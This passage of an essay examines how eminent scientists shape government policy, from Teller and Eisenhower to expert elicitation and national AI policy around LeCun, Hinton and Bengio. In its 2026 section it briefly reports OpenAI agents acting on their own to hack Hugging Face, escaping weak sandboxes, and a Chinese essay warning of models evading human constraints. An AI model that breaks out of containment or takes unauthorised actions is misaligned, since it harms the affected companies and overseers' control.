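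Meselson worried that articles about the threat of biological weapons might do more harm than good by giving the idea to someone who had never considered it, so he wrote most of his papers for private circulation. This may have been wise, but it meant that fewer people could check his arguments before they reached the president.

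## How such influence ends and what governments put in its place

Matthew Meselson changed his mind about Sverdlovsk after he collected evidence there himself. Most of the other advisers never changed theirs, so their influence had to end in some other way. There are five main possibilities:

- Something happens that everyone can see, such as a rocket landing on London.
- Somebody collects data that the expert does not control.
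- The expert's patron, usually a minister or a president, leaves office or loses interest.
- The expert retires or dies.
- Another adviser gets the same access and disagrees.

| Expert and subject | Roughly how long the influence lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Cherwell on the German rocket | June to October 1943, without deciding policy | A rival adviser with his own evidence |
| Bush on long-range missiles | 1945 to 1954 at the latest | Lighter bombs and new advisers |
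| Smalley on self-replicating machines | From 2001, with no clear end | Nothing so far, including his death |
| Kehoe on leaded petrol | 1925 to the early 1970s | Independent data, helped by catalytic converters |
| Titterton on nuclear tests | 1953 to the early 1960s | Questions from other departments |
| Duesberg on AIDS | 2000 to 2003, with effects until 2008 | A court, the cabinet, and finally Mbeki's departure |
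| Lighthill on AI research | 1973 to 1983 | Japan's computer project and the success of expert systems |

The dates are approximate, and several of these experts were not the main reason for adopting the policy. Still, the range is wide. Churchill could hear from a well-informed rival to Cherwell from the start, while nobody could properly contradict Kehoe until Clair Patterson learned to measure lead without contaminating the samples.

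When a scientist has wrongly dismissed a danger, waiting for a visible event is a bad way to correct the mistake, because the event may be the disaster itself. Whether an adviser loses a patron has little to do with whether the adviser was right, so a government can lose a good adviser this way as easily as a bad one.

### When a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research.

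The researchers used software to find other papers on topics closely related to each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. They counted each group of papers as a subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields. Research topics go out of fashion even when no star dies, so for comparison they also built 31,142 subfields around papers from the same journals and years by stars of similar age who were still alive.

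After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and cited different work, and the increase was largest among papers that later became very influential. The main results also held for the roughly 40% of stars who died suddenly.

The stars had rarely sat on the panels that awarded grants, so Azoulay and colleagues doubt that they had kept outsiders away by controlling the money. They think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge the stars. They also found some evidence that fewer outsiders arrived where the star's collaborators still had influence over funding.

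These findings concern papers in the life sciences, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying them even to other sciences. A minister can also change advisers much faster than a scientist can move into a new subfield, which may take years. The newcomers wrote no more papers in total than before, because they neglected their old subjects. The stars may well have done more good than harm over their careers.

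The study suggests one problem for governments. If scientists avoid challenging a star, a minister who consults other scientists may hear fewer objections than the evidence warrants. The star's death may not do much to fix this if the star's former colleagues sit on the next committee.

### Eisenhower and the clean bomb

In June 1957 American negotiators in London were proposing a temporary halt to nuclear tests, partly because people were worried about radioactive fallout. On 24 June three physicists from the University of California went to the White House to talk to President Eisenhower about a cleaner bomb. They were Ernest Lawrence, who had won a Nobel Prize for inventing the cyclotron; Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb; and Mark Mills. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested American bombs, also attended.

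A hydrogen bomb gets some of its energy by splitting heavy atoms and some by joining light ones. Splitting produces most of the fallout, so a bomb that relies more on joining is cleaner. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban* (1957), the physicists said they could already reduce fallout by 95% and expected to make it "essentially negligible". They strongly implied that this would take another four or five years of tests.

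Eisenhower was impressed. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* quotes him telling reporters two days later that he expected "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years.

The percentage made the bomb sound safer than it was. In *Memorandum From Washburn (USIA) to Cutler*, Washburn later calculated the contamination from fission for the US Information Agency, which handled American publicity abroad. A six-megaton bomb that got 5% of its energy from fission, the splitting of atoms, would still cause as much of this contamination as 15 Hiroshima bombs.

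Over 50 members of the Federation of American Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, made a different objection. They accepted that developing cleaner bombs would require tests, but thought reducing the risk of war was far more important. Teller and Lawrence were well qualified to say whether a cleaner bomb was possible, but their knowledge of physics could not settle whether it was worth more than a treaty.

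John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, also urged Eisenhower not to give up on a test ban, and Eisenhower said he would still try to negotiate one under strict conditions. By September the Western governments were offering a two-year halt to testing if the Soviet Union would also stop making nuclear material for weapons. The visit therefore seems to have changed Eisenhower's beliefs about bombs more than his government's proposals, but it gave him another reason to keep testing. In August he approved the next series of tests, Hardtack. *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1957) records that he had said he did not want to decide without hearing from Strauss.

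After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, Eisenhower began listening to more scientists. On 29 October, Isidor Rabi, a Nobel-winning physicist, presented the findings of a government science committee to him, according to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). The committee thought the warhead for the new Soviet missile had a defect, which Soviet scientists would probably find if they kept testing. Stopping tests soon might therefore preserve the American lead. Rabi also told Eisenhower that accepting the views of Teller and Lawrence had been a great mistake.

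Eisenhower replied that a congressional committee had asked him to see the two men and that he thought they were eminent in their field, which everyone in the room accepted. Strauss questioned the committee's assumptions and said the Soviets could always steal American secrets. Eisenhower did not pick a side, but asked for the rival groups of scientists to meet and work out, among other things, whether a country could test bombs without being detected.

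In November Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee and appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser. Scientists disagreed about how to detect nuclear tests, and minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission (1958) show that by January Eisenhower had, at Killian's suggestion, set up a panel of five to study the question. The panel included Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a test ban, and Harold Brown, who worked at Teller's laboratory. When Dulles met a group of disarmament advisers in April, both Strauss and Killian came to state their views, according to a State Department (1958) memorandum.

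In August 1958, Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year. The American moratorium began that autumn and lasted until 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

The policy changed after the advisers did, which is evidence that the new advisers mattered, but others were also pushing for a halt to testing. *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, in Foreign Relations of the United States, records that Dulles proposed a two-year halt because he worried about world opinion. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then announced that his country would stop testing on 31 March 1958. Not all the technical advice favoured stopping, and Foreign Relations of the United States also records a working group's warning that lighter warheads for submarine missiles might need more tests. The new advisers probably made it easier for Eisenhower to do what he had long said he wanted to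 do.

Officials were still passing on Teller's warnings after experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer to design a system for detecting tests. *Note From Gray to Goodpaster* reports Teller's belief that a country could develop bigger bombs underground with little risk of detection. This was a serious technical point, and the government was better off hearing it. But having more advisers does not help a president much if one of them controls what the others can tell him, and Teller now worried that his letters would go to Killian and that Eisenhower would see only a short, unflattering summary.

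### Europe's chief scientific adviser

The European Commission had a single chief scientific adviser for about three years. Its president, José Manuel Barroso, gave the job to Anne Glover, a molecular biologist who had advised the Scottish government. In July 2014 nine campaign groups, including Greenpeace, asked his successor, Jean-Claude Juncker, to abolish the post.

Their letter said the post "concentrates too much influence in one person", according to the Society of Biology's *Abolition of EC Chief Scientific Advisor role blow to evidenced based policy*. Corporate Europe Observatory, one of the groups, explained in *EFSA's director thinks Juncker does not need a Chief Scientific Adviser* (2014) that the EU already had agencies that assessed scientific evidence, and that a scientist who advised the president in secret could bypass them.

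This was a reasonable concern, but the campaigners also disliked Glover's opinions. Times Higher Education's *European Commission scraps chief scientific adviser post* (2014) reports that her support for genetically modified crops had irritated environmental groups. They might have minded the post less if she had opposed those crops. Forty scientific organisations and 773 individuals wrote to defend the post.

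Glover announced in November that Juncker would not replace her. The campaign may not have been the reason, because a Commission spokesperson told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the post had ended automatically with Barroso's term.

It is also doubtful that Glover had too much influence, despite her impressive title and direct access to the Commission's president. She says in The Independent's *Researchers attack Brussels for ousting top scientific adviser Professor Anne Glover* that many people in the Commission had not wanted a chief scientific adviser and that she was "often excluded from the essential information".

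In 2015 the European Commission replaced its single scientific adviser with the Scientific Advice Mechanism. Seven scientists give the advice, using evidence reviews by Europe's academies, and publish their opinions. Publication addresses the complaint about secrecy, though a single adviser could also have published their advice.

### In defence of one adviser

Congress asked for a review of nanotechnology in December 2003, and the National Research Council published it in 2006. That wait was acceptable for machines that nobody could build yet. But if a warehouse full of the new refrigerator coolant caught fire, the minister would need someone to phone that evening, and a review that took years would not help the fire brigade.

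A single adviser can also give a clear answer. A committee may settle its disagreements with wording vague enough for every member to sign, or it may fail to settle them, as Thabo Mbeki's AIDS panel did.

It is also easier to hold one person responsible than a committee. If a named adviser says a coolant is safe and it then causes kitchen fires, everyone knows whom to question, whereas members of a committee can each say they had doubts. This argument works only if the public knows what the adviser said, so it does not justify secret advice from one person.

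Governments can keep many of these advantages if their adviser's job is to report what specialists think, including where they disagree. Killian was supported by a committee, and Glover set up an advisory council, which the Commission disbanded when her post ended. A single adviser is riskier when the minister hears only that adviser's opinion.

### Testing the experts before using them

Officials who have more than an evening can use structured elicitation. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a version called the classical model, which Roger Cooke and his colleagues introduced in the 1980s. It combines experts' judgements according to how well they do on a test:

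1. Each expert answers questions from the field whose answers the officials know, or soon will. For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.
2. Analysts count how often the truth falls outside the range. A good expert should miss about once in ten questions. Such an expert would miss three or more out of ten about 7% of the time, and four or more only about 1% of the time. These probabilities serve as a simple accuracy score.
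3. The analysts multiply the accuracy score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges so wide that they were useless.
4. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. The rest get weights in proportion to their combined scores, and the analysts use those weights on the real question.

Suppose that three experts take a ten-question test about the coolant, and that the cutoff is 0.05. All the figures are invented:

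| Expert | Misses | Accuracy score | Information score | Weight | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel-winning chemist | 4 | 0.01 | 3 | 0 | 1% |
| Fire engineer | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 62.5% | 30% |
| Refrigerator designer | 2 | 0.26 | 1.5 | 37.5% | 20% |

A simple average gives a 17% chance that the danger is real, and the weighted average gives 26%. In the earlier example, a ban was worthwhile if the chance was above 20%, so the test would change the decision. The chemist gave the narrowest ranges, but they were wrong too often. Even without a cutoff, the chemist would get less than 3% of the weight.

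One study used this method to estimate how much damage ship-borne invasive species had done in the American Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 test questions on topics such as fish catches, before the government had published the figures. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. The analysts gave weight to only two of the nine. The weighted and unweighted middle estimates were similar, but the unweighted ranges were 34% wider on average.

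Experts often give unreliable uncertainty ranges. Across 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05, so a minister who picked one at random would have had about a one in four chance of getting someone with reliable ranges. Choosing by reputation may not improve those odds much, since Burgman and colleagues found it a poor guide to accuracy. Colson and Cooke add that weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them can also produce unreliable ranges.

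A fair test of the weights must use questions that did not help set them. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) calculated weights from about 80% of the test questions in each study and checked them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better overall than the equal-weight one in 42 of 49 studies because its ranges were narrower. The equal-weight combination was slightly more accurate on average, so a government that cares most about avoiding false confidence may not gain much from the weights.

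For single best estimates, a good part of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges. The typical error from averaging their middle estimates was 1.65 times the error from the weighted method and 1.46 times the error from combining their full ranges with equal weights. A government that has no time to write a test can therefore get much of the benefit by weighting the experts' ranges equally. Cooke helped to invent the method and co-wrote both evaluations, though Cooke and colleagues have made the data public for others to check.

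The method is much harder to use for dangers that have never happened. Colson and Cooke's earlier article, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, acknowledges that researchers can rarely check the answers to the questions they care about. For example, nobody can observe the Great Lakes as they would have been without the ships. An expert's results on the test are useful only if the test requires the same knowledge as the real question. Some questions may have no experts at all, which Colson and Cooke note can happen when the outcome depends heavily on how people behave, as it did when Cherwell guessed at German spending.

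A test could even have made things worse in 1943. The obvious questions would have been about solid-fuel rockets, and Alwyn Crow would probably have answered them very well. Officials could then have used his good score to justify trusting him about the V-2.

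## Artificial intelligence: LeCun in France, and countries whose best-known researchers warn

Testing scientists' knowledge of artificial intelligence would not help a government much in choosing whom to believe about it. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio would presumably all do very well if asked how neural networks learn. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. But they disagree about *catastrophic risk from AI*, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or its own actions. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the dangers of AI.

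In late 2023, while Britain was hosting the first international summit on AI safety, France was trying to weaken the European Union's rules for the most powerful models. LeCun, who is French, probably eased his country's worries about AI to some extent, but France had plenty of other reasons to resist the rules.

### LeCun's standing in France

LeCun earned his doctorate in Paris and then worked mostly in the United States. The World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun* lists research posts at AT&T and NEC, a professorship at New York University from 2003 and a job at Meta from 2013. At AT&T he developed neural networks that banks used to read handwritten cheques. At Meta he founded its AI research laboratory and became chief AI scientist. He now chairs his own company, AMI Labs, and belongs to the French Academy of Sciences.

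LeCun is a celebrity in French technology. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* describes the "hometown-hero welcome" he got at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, where he said large language models offered no path to human-level intelligence.

LeCun also affected French AI in a way that had little to do with his opinion of its dangers. Meta's research laboratory opened a Paris branch in 2015. Two of its researchers, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left to found Mistral with Arthur Mensch in 2023, and Mistral quickly became France's main hope of competing with the American laboratories. So LeCun had helped to create the industry that ministers now wanted to protect. The influence test would not count this, because it covers only the effects of an expert's judgement.

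### One seat out of fifteen

LeCun's formal role was fairly small. He was one of fifteen members of a commission that the French prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up in September 2023 to advise on AI. Its chairs were Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, and the economist Philippe Aghion. The two chairs were the witnesses when a parliamentary office held a hearing on the commission's conclusions (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024).

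The Artificial Intelligence Commission reported in March 2024. Its English summary, *Our AI* (2024), deals with extinction in one sentence. It mentions the "horror scenarios put forward by some" but states that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity".

This dismissal applied only to existing AI systems, so it did not address Hinton and Bengio's main worry, which was about future ones. Like Lighthill's forecast, it covered a limited period, and a minister reading quickly could easily have missed the word "today's".

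The commission took other dangers seriously, including cyberattacks, disinformation, and the concentration of the technology in the hands of a few countries, companies or individuals. It also proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The proposal does not look like LeCun's idea, since he has often argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave research alone.

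Most of the summary is about money. It reports that American investment in AI was 20 times as large as French investment, and still three or four times as large after adjusting for the difference in wealth. It recommends public investment of €5 billion a year for five years, and estimates that automation could add €250 billion to €420 billion to France's annual output after ten years. If a famous scholar influenced this document, Aghion may be a likelier candidate than LeCun.

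Several members had a direct interest in the answer. LeCun worked for Meta, Joëlle Barral worked for Google, and Mensch ran Mistral. Cédric O, who was minister for digital affairs until 2022, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. None of the fifteen members was known mainly for research on catastrophic risk. Readers therefore had good reason to discount the report's one reassuring sentence, much as Richard Smalley's interest in nanotechnology funding was a reason to be careful with his view of grey goo.

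In the commission's defence, few people outside the companies that built the latest models understood them. The members also included a trade unionist, a law professor and academic researchers, and they did not all want the same thing. Strict rules might have suited Google, which could afford to comply, better than Mistral, a new company. But a researcher who shared Bengio's concerns could have sat on the commission without endangering its economic advice, and the other members would have had to respond to those concerns.

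### France against the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the first draft mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring. In 2023 the European Parliament added rules for the general-purpose models that companies build other products on. That November France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper asking the EU to let the developers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

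Against France's wishes, the deal that negotiators reached in December required the developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Macron complained a few days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. France accepted the law the following February. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, writes that France "almost sank" the act.

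Under the influence test, it is hard to give LeCun much credit or blame for this. Macron had been promoting openness in AI since at least 2018, and Pouget traces the French government's support for open-source software as a route to independence back at least a decade. He also places Macron's wish for a European "third way", separate from the United States and China, in a tradition going back to Charles de Gaulle. A government with these views was always likely to distrust safety rules that the biggest American companies could accept.

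The commission's report shows how strong this distrust was. In October 2023, President Biden ordered American cloud companies to tell the government when foreigners used their computers to train powerful models. According to Pouget, the report called this an attempt to slow down foreign AI, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination. The order also required American developers to report on their own models, but Pouget thinks this did not impress the commission.

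People with better access to policymakers than LeCun were making much the same argument. O, who had served in government, argued publicly against strict rules for models. Mensch wanted the law to regulate products, not the underlying models. Executives at large companies, including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, had signed an open letter in June 2023 warning that the act would harm European competitiveness.

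Germany and Italy can be roughly compared with France. Both signed the same paper, though neither had a scientist as famous as LeCun telling it that catastrophe was science fiction. Germany did have Aleph Alpha, a company that hoped to become a European rival to OpenAI. If they could reach this position without LeCun, France probably could have too.

The argument that lighter rules would free Europe from American technology also has a weakness. In February 2024, a few weeks after France accepted the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also made a small investment in the company. Some members of the European Parliament, who had heard the argument for months, were furious. The deal suggests that Mistral's interests and France's were easier to confuse than French ministers had realised. It doesn't show that the ministers were insincere, since they may not have known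 about the deal.

LeCun's position was odd because he was a senior employee of Meta, an American technology giant. But Meta gave away its Llama models for others to download and adapt, so French companies could use them without asking its permission each time. Meta and the French government had similar enough goals on openness that LeCun could argue for both at once.

LeCun probably mattered most as an answer to Hinton and Bengio, who had both signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 saying that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. A minister who wanted to resist the new rules could hardly say that the experts were mistaken without naming an expert who thought so. Boswell would call this a substantiating use of expertise. France had other sceptics, including Luc Julia, a commission member who helped create Apple's Siri, but none of them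 had shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Peter Duesberg was hard to replace in South Africa for a similar reason, although far more of LeCun's colleagues agreed with him than ever agreed with Duesberg.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

France hosted the next big AI summit in February 2025, called it the AI Action Summit, and used it to announce about €109 billion of private investment. France had also just set up a national institute for evaluating AI systems. Safety, which had been the main subject in Britain, was still on the agenda but was no longer the focus.

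Events then drew attention back to AI safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company with French founders that hosts AI models for others to use. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people at the leading laboratories sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September.

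On 14 October, Macron devoted an entire defence council, where the president decides military and security matters, to AI. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, compares this to the treatment of nuclear weapons and space. She also notes that almost two years after the EU's deadline, French companies' security obligations still depended on a cybersecurity law that the National Assembly had not debated in full session.

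That month, attackers broke into the refrigeration networks of about 700 French shops and made the cooling units defrost, which spoiled food and started fires. France blamed Iran. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called it the first large-scale act of cyber sabotage on French soil. Barrot accused a government, not an AI model, but the attack made it easier to see why a model that is good at hacking might be a problem.

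On 9 November Macron held a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace. *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (Intelligence Online, 2026) had described it beforehand as a gathering of European practitioners and researchers. About 50 people took part, many by video. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Macron said afterwards that AI's very rapid advance posed "real risks to our collective security".

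The meeting produced a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its first commitment is a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. It also calls for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and verification. Macron summed up the priorities as independent public evaluation of the models, faster alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

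These are close to the duties in the AI Act that France had tried to replace with codes of conduct three years earlier. But the Paris Call is a set of promises, so France had accepted the aims of those rules but kept its preferred method. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. The companies promised outside testing and ways to shut their models down, but did not agree on a limit to the risk they could take.

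Six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, did not sign either, though it is new and most of the companies that did already sell models.

It is unclear whether LeCun took part in the meeting or what he thought of the result, but his opinion of the danger had not changed. Forlini, who interviewed him for an article published on 1 October, reports that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. LeCun blamed the Hugging Face incident on badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents, and called such incidents "totally preventable". According to 박 (2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*), he told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that an AI takeover was science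 fiction, and argued against slowing development.

### Did events outweigh him, or was he never holding the policy up?

The last part of the influence test is inconclusive here, because French policy changed even though LeCun's view stayed the same. His dismissal of the dangers may never have been the reason for the earlier policy, or it may have been the reason until an AI hacked a company with French founders and his reassurance was no longer enough.

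If a large shock changes a country's position despite a prominent scientist's support for the old one, we still cannot tell whether the scientist's influence had been keeping that position in place before the shock. We would also need to know whether other causes would have kept it in place without the scientist. France had several such causes in Macron's industrial policy, Mistral, and a long-standing wish not to depend on the United States. That favours the first story for the policy itself.

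The second story is more plausible for what officials said about extinction. Mistral's interests explain why France wanted lighter rules, but a government could want those without believing that human extinction is a "horror scenario". It could accept that the danger was real and still argue that codes of conduct were the best way to deal with it. The commission instead dismissed the danger, and having a man of LeCun's reputation in the room may have made it more comfortable doing so.

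It would be easier to choose between these explanations if ministers had given their reasons in 2023, or if LeCun had changed his mind while nothing else changed. That was conceivable, since Bengio changed his mind in 2023. If LeCun had joined the warning that year, France would probably still have fought for Mistral, but the commission would have found it much harder to write its sentence about the end of humanity.

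The change in France may also be smaller than it looks. In 2024, when LeCun was a member, the commission proposed an international body with binding standards, which is stronger than the Paris Call. The declaration still promises AI that is "widely available to all" and an environment that encourages innovation. Macron's phrase about collective security could refer mainly to hacking, which the commission had also listed as a danger. Someone can worry about AI-assisted attacks on supermarkets and agree with LeCun that no machine is about to take over the world. The companies' promise to build ways to shut down their models suggests that people at the meeting were also thinking about loss of control, but we can't infer from it how likely Macron thinks that is.

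France still has eminent sceptics close to the state. Michael I. Jordan, one of the most influential researchers in machine learning, now works full-time in Paris for Inria, the national institute for digital science. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he called superintelligence a science-fiction term and said it was very harmful for such talk to become the dominant discourse. Macron still held his meeting a month later. If two such eminent scientists could not prevent it, the support of one was probably not essential to the earlier policy.

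### Britain and Canada

Hinton was born in London and spent most of his career in Toronto, so Britain and Canada can both claim him. He left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and won a Nobel Prize in physics the next year.

In Britain, scientists seem at first to have changed the government's position. In March 2023 the government published plans for light regulation of AI, with little on catastrophic risks. Hinton resigned on 1 May. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. By 7 June Sunak had announced the safety summit.

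Five weeks is very fast for a government, but other events that spring may also explain the speed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and thousands of people, including Bengio, signed an open letter asking for a pause in training more powerful models. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in something after it left the EU, and a summit was a cheap way to do it. The company heads had an hour with the prime minister, while Hinton was mostly giving interviews. He may have changed the public mood without much influencing the decision.

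Bengio had a more official role. After the summit, Britain asked him to chair an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The report drew on dozens of specialists and nominees from about 30 countries, and set out where they disagreed. Bengio was collecting other people's judgements, so the report should not be read as one famous scientist's opinion.

Sunak lost the 2024 election. In January 2025 the Labour government published a plan mostly about using AI for growth, and a month later it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security, though Hinton was as worried as ever. On 30 November 2026 another Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) had reported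 on the evening of the Paris meeting that Britain wanted to take international rules for AI to the G20 in 2027. But Britain was not among the six countries that signed the Paris Call.

Canada should be the easiest place to see scientists' influence, because Hinton and Bengio both live there and the government has listened to Bengio for years. He helped lead its advisory council on AI and testified to a parliamentary committee in favour of a bill to regulate high-impact AI systems. But the government had introduced that bill in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before Bengio began warning about extinction. The bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament.

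The budget gives a better idea of Canada's priorities. In April 2024 the government announced C$2.4 billion for AI, most of it for computing power and C$50 million, or about 2%, for a safety institute. In June 2025 the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. Earlier that month, Bengio had launched LawZero, a non-profit to develop safer AI.

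Canada signed the Paris Call in November 2026, and Bengio's LawZero was among the research groups that supported it. Bengio therefore had at least as visible a role in the French declaration as LeCun.

### China and Japan

Andrew Yao won the Turing Award in 2000 and teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2023 he and Bengio joined a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists on how to prevent AI catastrophes. The next year he, Hinton, Bengio and others published an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control.

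Yao has standing with the Chinese leadership. Xi Jinping wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his teaching and research. But we cannot tell from the letter whether Xi ever asked for Yao's views on losing control of AI.

In October 2023, the month of the first of those meetings, China published an AI governance initiative that said AI should always remain under human control. The initiative must have been in preparation before the scientists met. The Communist Party also had its own reasons to favor the idea, because it seeks broad control and already required chatbots to respect socialist values. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, went much further, warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

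That is close to what Yao has been saying, but also to what Hinton, Bengio and Amodei have been saying, and officials in Beijing can read all of them. China agreed with the warning but, unlike the other governments that had accepted one, did not sign the Paris Call.

Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, is probably Japan's best-known AI researcher, and he has a stronger official position than any of the others. Since 2023 he has chaired the council that advises the Japanese government on AI strategy. In a popular 2015 book he dismissed the idea of AI conquering humanity as a fantasy, arguing that intelligence does not come with a living creature's drive to survive. Since then he has focused more on getting Japanese companies and students to use AI than on catastrophe.

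Japan's policy fits this. It led the G7 in writing a voluntary code for AI developers in 2023, and in May 2025 it passed an AI promotion law that contains no fines. But Japan had long complained of falling behind in software, and its population is shrinking, so it had strong reasons to want more automation whoever chaired the council. The government may well have chosen Matsuo because he agreed with it. Japan did not sign the Paris Call, although Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, did.

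### Do countries follow their scientists?

| Country and scientist | 2023–24 | 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: LeCun dismisses the danger | Resisted EU rules for powerful models | Summit focused on investment | Hosted and signed the Paris Call |
| Britain: Hinton warns | Hosted the first safety summit | Plan for growth, renamed safety institute | Called for lasting human control of AI |
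| Canada: Bengio and Hinton warn | Debated a bill on high-impact AI | Bill died, less emphasis on regulation | Signed the Paris Call |
| China: Yao warns | Called for human control of AI | Proposed a global AI organisation | Party journal warned of extinction |
| Japan: Matsuo long thought a takeover unrealistic | Led a voluntary G7 code | Law without fines | Did not sign the Paris Call |

In 2023 and 2024, all five governments could be said to agree with their best-known researchers. If each had picked its position by tossing a coin, all five would match only about 3% of the time.

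But these five cases were not independent, because the governments were negotiating with one another at the same summits. It is also easy to classify each government in a way that fits the pattern once one knows the outcome. Canada's bill, for example, was mostly about discrimination and other everyday harms, so counting it as a response to Bengio's fear of extinction is generous.

Policy then stopped following this pattern. Britain and Canada became less cautious in 2025 although Hinton and Bengio kept warning of the dangers, and France became more cautious in 2026 although LeCun kept dismissing them. Because the scientists' opinions stayed the same, they cannot by themselves explain these changes, but changes in the scientists' access to policymakers might. Bengio's organisation supported a French declaration in 2026, and Macron may have started to listen to Bengio more.

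The companies in each country explain the early differences at least as well as their best-known researchers do. France and Germany had young firms that hoped to catch up with the Americans, and rules for powerful models looked like a threat to those firms. Britain's leading laboratory, DeepMind, already belonged to Google, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the statement on extinction. A change of government helps to explain Britain's shift in 2025. The incidents of 2026 affected everyone, which may be why such different governments began to sound alike that autumn.

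It is also hard to say which scientist belongs to which country. Bengio was born in Paris, and LeCun has lived in the United States for most of his adult life. Forlini notes that Bessent shares LeCun's view that the summer's incidents were preventable. Bessent attended the Paris meeting, and the United States did not sign. Nobody explains this by saying that Washington was following LeCun, its famous scientist in New York, perhaps because there are so many other possible explanations. There were many other possible explanations in France's case too.

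## What expert scepticism about AI catastrophe is worth as evidence

LeCun may be right about the danger even if he had little effect on French policy. A minister who hears him call an AI takeover science fiction has to decide how much to lower the government's estimate of the risk. That depends on LeCun's reasons, which specialists in several fields can check, and on how likely he would be to say the same thing if the danger were real.

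### Four claims and the knowledge they need

Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quotes LeCun calling the threat to humanity's existence "preposterously ridiculous". Three years later, LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents. His confidence rests on at least four separate claims.

LeCun's best-known claim is that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence. These systems, which include the ones behind ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and touching the world. Brown University (2026) quotes him telling an audience that hundreds of billions of dollars depend on language models becoming as intelligent as people, an idea he called "complete BS". French Tech Journal reports that he nonetheless considers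 them superhuman at translation and some coding.

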